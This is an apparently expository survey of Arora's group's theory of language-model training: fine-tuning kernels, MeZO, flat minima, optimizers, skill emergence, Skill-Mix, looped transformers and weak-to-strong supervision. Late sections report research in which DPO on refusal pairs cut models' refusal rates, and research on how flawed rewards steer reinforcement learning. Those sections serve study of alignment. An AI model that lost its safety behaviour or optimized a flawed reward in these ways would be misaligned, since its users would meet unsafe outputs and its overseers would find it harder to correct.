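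They added a prompt that turned each task into filling in a blank, much like the sentence completion in Malladi's 2020 paper with Saunshi and Arora. They proved that if a good enough pretrained model could already solve the task in this form, fine-tuning a very wide model follows the kernel theory. To follow the theory, the model's output must change by about as much as a linear approximation predicts, and the kernel must stay nearly the same.

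The kernel reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently met both conditions on eight. The researchers set the conditions' numerical thresholds by hand. With 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% on one set of film reviews, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning with SGD. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it scored only 77.8%, compared with 93.2%.

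The kernel needed a suitable prompt to perform close to fine-tuning. Without a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the kernel did poorly on TREC because the prompt was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, their prompt often produced ungrammatical text.

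The kernel theory also helps explain LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each. LoRA in effect replaces each gradient with a random projection of it. Random projections to enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products, so the kernel hardly changes. This explanation applies only to tasks where fine-tuning follows the kernel theory.

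### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, must store many intermediate results. Fine-tuning can therefore take up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, avoided backpropagation with a method called MeZO. It estimates the slope of the loss in one random direction at a time. Each step works as follows:

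1. Pick a random seed and use it to generate a random direction z, with one number for each parameter.
2. Add εz to the parameters, where ε is small, and measure the loss on a batch of data.
3. Subtract 2εz and measure the loss again.
4. Restore the parameters and divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε to get the slope along z.
5. Move the parameters by −(learning rate × slope) × z.

For example, if ε is 0.001 and the losses are 2.0003 and 1.9999, the slope is 0.0004 / 0.002, or 0.2. Storing z would double the memory, so MeZO generates it again from the seed each time. As a result, a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory could fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with a limit of 2.7 billion using backpropagation and the Adam optimizer.

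The researchers compared MeZO with ordinary fine-tuning on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The best of three versions of MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or scored within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks. On the SQuAD question-answering test, it scored 84.7 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.9. The gap was larger on a small test of logical inference, where it scored 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9%.

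MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, but each step was much faster. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it needed half as many GPU-hours, though the researchers note that this saving depends on the implementation.

MeZO can also train directly on measures that have no useful gradient, such as accuracy, but this worked less well than training on the usual loss. On TREC with a smaller model, it scored 68.6% instead of 94.3%.

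Classical theory predicts that MeZO would be impractically slow, because a random direction in billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the number of steps could grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Malladi and colleagues proved that the slowdown instead depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature, which is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves substantially. If the loss curves equally in ten directions and is flat in all others, the effective rank is ten.

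The MeZO paper didn't measure the effective rank for its large models because that would have taken too much computation. It relied on other researchers' evidence that the rank is low in trained networks. MeZO also worked only when prompts were used, as the theory would suggest if a prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining.

### Noise and flat minima

A large network usually has many parameter settings with zero loss, and they can form a connected surface, like the floor of a valley. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, showed how noise in the training steps keeps the parameters moving along this floor. (The Li here is Zhiyuan Li.)

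A loss with two parameters shows how this happens:

L(x, y) = ½(1 + y²)x²

The loss is zero along the line x = 0, so plain gradient descent stops once it gets there. This valley is widest at y = 0, where its curvature, 1 + y², is smallest. Noise keeps pushing x away from 0. The gradient with respect to y is yx², so whenever x is nonzero, the next step moves y slightly towards 0. The pushes on x average out, but the steps in y add up because they always point towards the wider part of the valley.

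With learning rate η, x² is typically of order η, so y moves by about η² per step. A noticeable change takes about 1/η² steps, or 10,000 for a learning rate of 0.01. Guy Blanc and colleagues analysed this drift in 2020, but only for η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters hardly move if η is small. Li and colleagues described the whole movement in the limit of small learning rates and allowed noise of any shape. The result about drift towards flatter minima applies to label noise, which randomly alters the correct answers during training.

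They also proved that label noise can move a model out of the regime where the kernel theory applies. In the kind of linear model they studied, only k of d inputs matter. Training with label noise needs on the order of k × ln d examples, whereas plain gradient descent that starts in the kernel regime needs on the order of d. For k = 10 and d = 1 million, that is about 138 examples compared with 1 million, ignoring constant factors.

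Many researchers thought flatness might explain generalization. In a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures of a network, those based on sharpness, the opposite of flatness, best predicted generalization, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a training method that lowers the loss and its sharpness together.

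Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by training four kinds of two-layer network to multiply the first two inputs. Some had bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input, and others had simplified versions of batch or layer normalization, which rescale the units' outputs.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? (proof) | Does SAM generalize? (experiment) |
|---|---|---|
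| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

With bias terms, a network can have a separate unit for each training example that responds only to that example, so the network outputs 0 for every new input. The experiments used 100 training examples out of about a billion possible inputs, so such a network would be wrong on almost all of them. Yet it is as flat as any solution that fits the data. Another equally flat solution uses only four units and is always right. SAM found flatter solutions than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but its solutions generalized much worse.

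The layer-normalization result is more surprising because SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly, even though good and bad solutions are again equally flat. Something other than flatness must explain this, but the researchers did not identify it. Their networks were tiny and their data artificial, but the result still rules out flatness as a universal explanation. Li's earlier theorem still holds because it describes where noise moves the parameters and does not guarantee that flat solutions generalize.

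### Faster optimizers

Zhiyuan Li and Ma also used the curvature of the loss to try to speed up pretraining. The standard optimizer for language models, Adam (usually in a version called AdamW), divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides by an estimate of the curvature instead, so parameters take smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. It saves computation by updating the estimate only every few steps, and it limits the size of each step in case the estimate is poor.

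Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia was twice as fast as Adam in steps, total computation and time on models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also proved, in a much simplified setting, that its running time does not increase when the curvature differs greatly between directions.

Later tests cast doubt on such large gains. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tried Sophia on two other kinds of language model, BERT and T5, and ran into numerical failures and unstable training before making adjustments. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Sophia. Three of the four researchers, David Hall, Percy Liang and Ma, had also worked on Sophia. (Percy Liang is not the Yingyu Liang who worked with Arora.)

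They found that many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned version of AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The Sophia paper was one of those that had used the untuned settings. Comparisons are also unfair when they copy settings from one optimizer to another. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

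No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradients by matrices instead of scaling each parameter separately. Their speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. That reduces the training data needed to reach a given loss by about 9%, whereas a doubling in speed would halve it.

The ranking of the alternatives is less certain. A 2025 study by Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and AdEMAMix, two optimizers that adjust parameters individually, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between that study and their own to batch size. The most carefully tuned tests in Semenov's study used smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier and favour methods that average out noise.

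## Experiments on language models

A faster optimizer lowers a language model's loss sooner, but the loss does not show which tasks the model can do. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) proposed a link between loss and ability that does not depend on how training works. They assumed that loss falls predictably as models grow, and worked out what a fall implies about skills such as using a metaphor or identifying what a pronoun refers to. Arora's group then tested how well real models combine skills.

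### How a lower loss could bring new skills

For the Chinchilla family of language models, the loss on new text is roughly

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, and the rest is the excess loss. Raising D from 100 billion to 1 trillion cuts the last term from 0.34 to 0.18. This drop is a small share of the total loss, but increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves the excess.

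Arora and Goyal argue that a language model's excess loss reflects its misunderstanding of the text. They use an example from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" means the councilmen, but a model might give each reading a probability of one half. The theory assumes that if multiple-choice questions about such points are added to each text, the model's errors on them closely track its excess loss.

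It also assumes that each text needs k skills, drawn independently at random. A model's error rate on a skill is roughly the share of texts needing that skill on which it fails. A model that fails on 5% of texts might concentrate its failures on a few skills, but the proof shows that this cannot happen to many skills at once. For any one set of failed texts, it is extremely unlikely that the random links between texts and skills connect the set heavily to a large group of skills. There are many possible sets of failed texts, but if k is large enough, the chance that any of them is connected in this way is still small.

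More exactly, let θ be the share of texts on which the model fails. At least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

H(θ) < kθ × KL(βα, α)

H(θ) is the entropy of θ, which measures how many sets of failed texts are possible. KL(p, q) is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures how unlikely the bad links are. If θ is 5% and each text needs eight skills, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 17%. With 16 skills per text, the limit is about 13%. The theory therefore predicts that models learn skills better from complex text than from simple text at the same loss.

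The same argument extends to combinations of skills. If a larger model fails on half as many texts, and the texts are joined at random into pairs, a pair contains a failure about as often as a single text did for the smaller model. Each pair of texts needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs of skills, so the earlier calculation applies with pairs of skills in place of single skills. After a tenfold scale-up, the guarantee for pairs matches the earlier guarantee for single skills. Two more tenfold scale-ups extend it to groups of eight. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose eight skills from 10,000, far more than a training set of 10 trillion tokens could illustrate, so the model must handle many combinations it has never seen.

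The theory's main weakness is that it uses no information about a model except its loss, so it cannot explain why Liu and colleagues' networks had almost the same loss but different downstream accuracy. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that such differences occur. They also note that multiple-choice questions test some skills poorly, because an answer option that explains a joke, for example, gives the joke away.

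The assumption that skills occur independently is also doubtful, because related skills tend to occur together. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Yifan Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) describe dense clusters of related skills and a long tail of rare combinations. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as news and mathematics, but assume that skills mix randomly within each. Their guarantee is also an average over text like the training data, so a model can satisfy it and still fail at particular skills or combinations.

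### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test. The test picks k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic, such as sewing or duelling, from a list of 100. The model must write a sensible text on the topic that uses all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. A grading model gives one point for each skill used and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

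The table shows how often models from 2023 earned full marks from GPT-4, which graded their answers. Each model had three attempts at a prompt, and only the best one counted. The harsher version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
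| GPT-4, harsher version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Scores depended on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was the grader, GPT-4 scored 63% instead of 36% on five-skill prompts, and LLaMA models scored better relative to others. The test also showed that some models did well mainly on popular benchmarks. Tigerbot-70B-Chat, for example, ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on one leaderboard but earned full marks on only 6% of two-skill prompts.

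Choosing 5 of 100 skills and one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion prompts, too many for a developer to prepare an answer to each. This count alone does not prove that GPT-4's answers were new, because a training set can contain 50 billion sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how rare the skills are. Without the 17 common ones, the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently, the expected number of training examples for a five-skill prompt is at most

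0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of prompts should then have an example in the training data, yet GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. Even if it copied every available example, more than a third of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, at most about 0.1% of prompts should have an example, and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%. The estimate relies on a public collection of text because GPT-4's training data are secret, and the researchers checked only pairs of skills for independence. If some skills tend to occur together, the training data could contain more examples to copy than estimated.

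Skill-Mix supports the theory only loosely. Larger LLaMA-2 models handled more skills, but all three sizes shared the same training data, whereas the tenfold scaling in the theory increases both data and parameters. Skill-Mix also tests writing, while the theory concerns understanding text.

### Teaching models to combine skills

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether fine-tuning could teach small models to combine skills. They used 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills combined only literary and rhetorical ones. The test used other kinds, such as logic and common sense, which appeared in the fine-tuning texts only one at a time. The table gives the share of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's answers that earned full marks on these held-out skills.

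| Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on texts that each showed a single skill hardly improved the model's ability to combine three, so most of the gain came from training on texts that combined skills. Another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved from 8% to 49% at combining three skills. Training also helped models combine more skills than any training text did, but only slightly. Zhao and colleagues point out that the 2023 theory does not cover these results, because it deals only with combining skills that occur in the training data. They repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus to check that GPT-4 was not simply favouring models trained on its own writing.

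Arora's group then used random pairs of skills to generate general training data, in a method called Instruct-SkillMix. Wei, Du and colleagues replaced the random choice with one based on how skills occur together. Their method searches for varied combinations, but starts among related skills so that the instructions make sense. Without extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.2 on WildBench, a test of complex instructions. Training on 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples lowered the score to 30.8, while training on 4,000 examples from the newer method raised it to 36.3. This suggests that assuming skills are independent is more suitable in a proof than in choosing training data.

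Others have extended the idea from training to reasoning. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) used a related graph of skills and texts and modeled reasoning as a random search through learned skills. They derived the pattern, already known from experiments, that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on an answer. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studies models that must learn a combined task from examples in the prompt. Its experiments suggest that success depends on recognizing the task as a combination and matching each step to the right skill.

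### Finding a skill inside a model

Panigrahi's *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) examines where a skill resides in a network, a question the skill theory does not address. The researchers start with a pretrained model and a version fine-tuned for one task, then use optimization to search for a very small set of parameters that accounts for the difference in performance. They copy the fine-tuned values of those parameters into the pretrained model and leave everything else unchanged.

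Transplanting about 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's parameters into the pretrained model kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance, with no further training. When one model had learned several tasks, the sets of parameters for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared more. These parameters may only activate abilities that the pretrained model already had, so the result does not show that they contain the whole skill. This interpretation fits the kernel view of fine-tuning as a small change. According to Princeton University, Panigrahi's 2026 thesis adds that localized skills can improve performance on tasks unlike the training data.

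Later work looks for skills in larger units. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) links abilities to single attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. One head in Llama-3.2-3B accounted for 36.7 points of the model's 60.4% score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, but only 1.3 points of its score on a set of mathematics problems. Without that head, the model's MMLU score would be 23.7%, about the level of guessing, so the model may need the head more for the multiple-choice format than for the knowledge.

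### Depth without more parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, including Zhiyuan Li, studied how strongly a model's reasoning depends on its size in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). They used looped transformers, which pass their data through the same layers several times. Four layers looped six times do as much computation as 24 separate layers, with a sixth of the layer parameters.

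On some problems, accuracy depended almost entirely on depth. In a test of adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer had 0% accuracy, the same layer looped 12 times had 99.6%, and 12 separate layers had 100%.

The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, with a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters as the baseline. Perplexity is a form of the loss, so lower is better. The table's other columns are average scores. Closed-book questions test memory, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

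| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, used once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

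Looping helped reasoning more than memory. The four-layer looped model had a clearly higher loss than the baseline and did worse at recalling facts, but it did better on simple reasoning. A looped model has fewer parameters than an ordinary model of the same depth but doesn't use less computation.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can, in principle, imitate T steps of written reasoning with T loops. The model keeps its intermediate results in internal vectors instead of writing them out. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) builds on this approach with a model that repeatedly refines a fixed set of these vectors together, rather than producing its hidden reasoning one step at a time.

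### Preferred answers and imperfect rewards

Developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to widen the gap

ln(probability of preferred answer) − ln(probability of rejected answer)

The gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose each answer starts at 40%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 20% and the rejected one to 1%. The gap grows from 0 to about 3, as intended, but the total probability of all other answers rises from 20% to 79%.

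In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that training a language model to prefer one answer to another can shift probability from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", on average the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

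Their explanation relies on directions between word vectors carrying meaning. The model has an output vector for each word, and a training step favours words whose vectors point in the direction v(preferred) − v(rejected). If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels much of their shared meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word, and may even favour its opposite.

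For longer answers, the researchers measured similarity with a score called CHES. If a is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer and b is the sum over the rejected one,

CHES = a·b − |a|²

A high score means that the model represents the answers similarly. On a standard preference dataset, training on groups of examples with higher scores reduced the probability of preferred answers more. The theory behind the score simplifies the network by treating its internal vectors as freely adjustable, but the prediction held in ordinary training.

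The effect can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers had two models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests, then used DPO to teach them to refuse. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were already refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also raised them, but by less.

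Reinforcement learning, the other main approach, gives each answer a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward is usually an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, with Arora as a co-author, proved that some errors in the reward speed up learning. In their simplest case, training raises an answer's score within the model at the rate

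probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.3, an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.07 and the excellent one's at 0.0084, so the model comes to favour the mediocre answer and can keep doing so for a long time. If the mediocre answer wrongly receives a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01, and the excellent answer's score grows while the mediocre one's declines.

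Some reward errors do little harm, such as a wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never gives. The proofs cover a simple model with one prompt and exact gradients. In experiments on language models, measures of reward quality that accounted for how much harm different errors do usually predicted the results of training better than the standard measure, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The researchers also found that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the model gives them much more often than fully correct ones.

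### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Human feedback becomes less reliable when a model is more capable than the people judging it. OpenAI researchers studied a version of this problem by training GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model. GPT-4 usually did better than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), by Medvedev, Lyu, Arora, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed that weak-to-strong generalization does not require pretraining or a complex model. Teacher and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. The teacher is narrow and fits the true function as well as its width allows. The student is much wider and is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

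The student's training must stop early, because with unlimited training it would copy the teacher's mistakes too. If the student learns a component of the teacher's output at speed λ, it has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of that component after time t. Suppose λ is 1 for the component that contains the true function and 0.01 for those that contain most of the teacher's mistakes. At t = 5, the student has copied 99.3% of the first but only 4.9% of the others.

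The student can improve on the teacher only up to a limit. Suppose the true function has size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.01. Because the teacher is the best fit for its width, its output contains 0.99 of the true function plus unrelated mistakes. The student can ignore the mistakes but cannot recover the missing 0.01, so its squared error is at least 0.01², or 0.0001. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is always at least on the order of the square of the teacher's. They also proved that linear networks can reach this limit. For networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear kind, they proved a weaker guarantee, in which the teacher's error is raised to the power 1.49 instead of 2.

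Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that a ReLU student's error can also fall to roughly the square of its teacher's, provided that the networks' random features behave like Gaussian ones. Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the 2025 theorem, had suggested the topic to them. They also found cases with less improvement or none. For instance, if the true function mixes simple and complex parts, the best time to stop training for one part may be wrong for another.

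In these theorems, the teacher makes mistakes only because it is too narrow. Human supervisors can also make systematic mistakes, and stopping training early would not remove those that the student learns as quickly as the correct answers.

Li and Arora received an OpenAI grant in April 2024 to study weak-to-strong generalization, from a programme that funded 50 of 2,700 applicants. According to a *Research Highlight* from TTIC, Li's institute in Chicago, they aimed to explain the effect theoretically and design better algorithms, since simple fine-tuning on weak supervision was not enough. In September 2025, Li announced that he, Arora and Wei Hu had won $3 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for work on skill composition and emergent behaviour.

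Arora also has a safety project funded by the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, gives a lower bound on risk, because each failure found shows that the risk is at least that great. Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora* describes a plan, based on the theory of skill emergence and research into models' knowledge of their own skills, to measure an upper bound. An upper bound needs a different kind of result from the 2023 theorem, which guarantees only a minimum level of competence.
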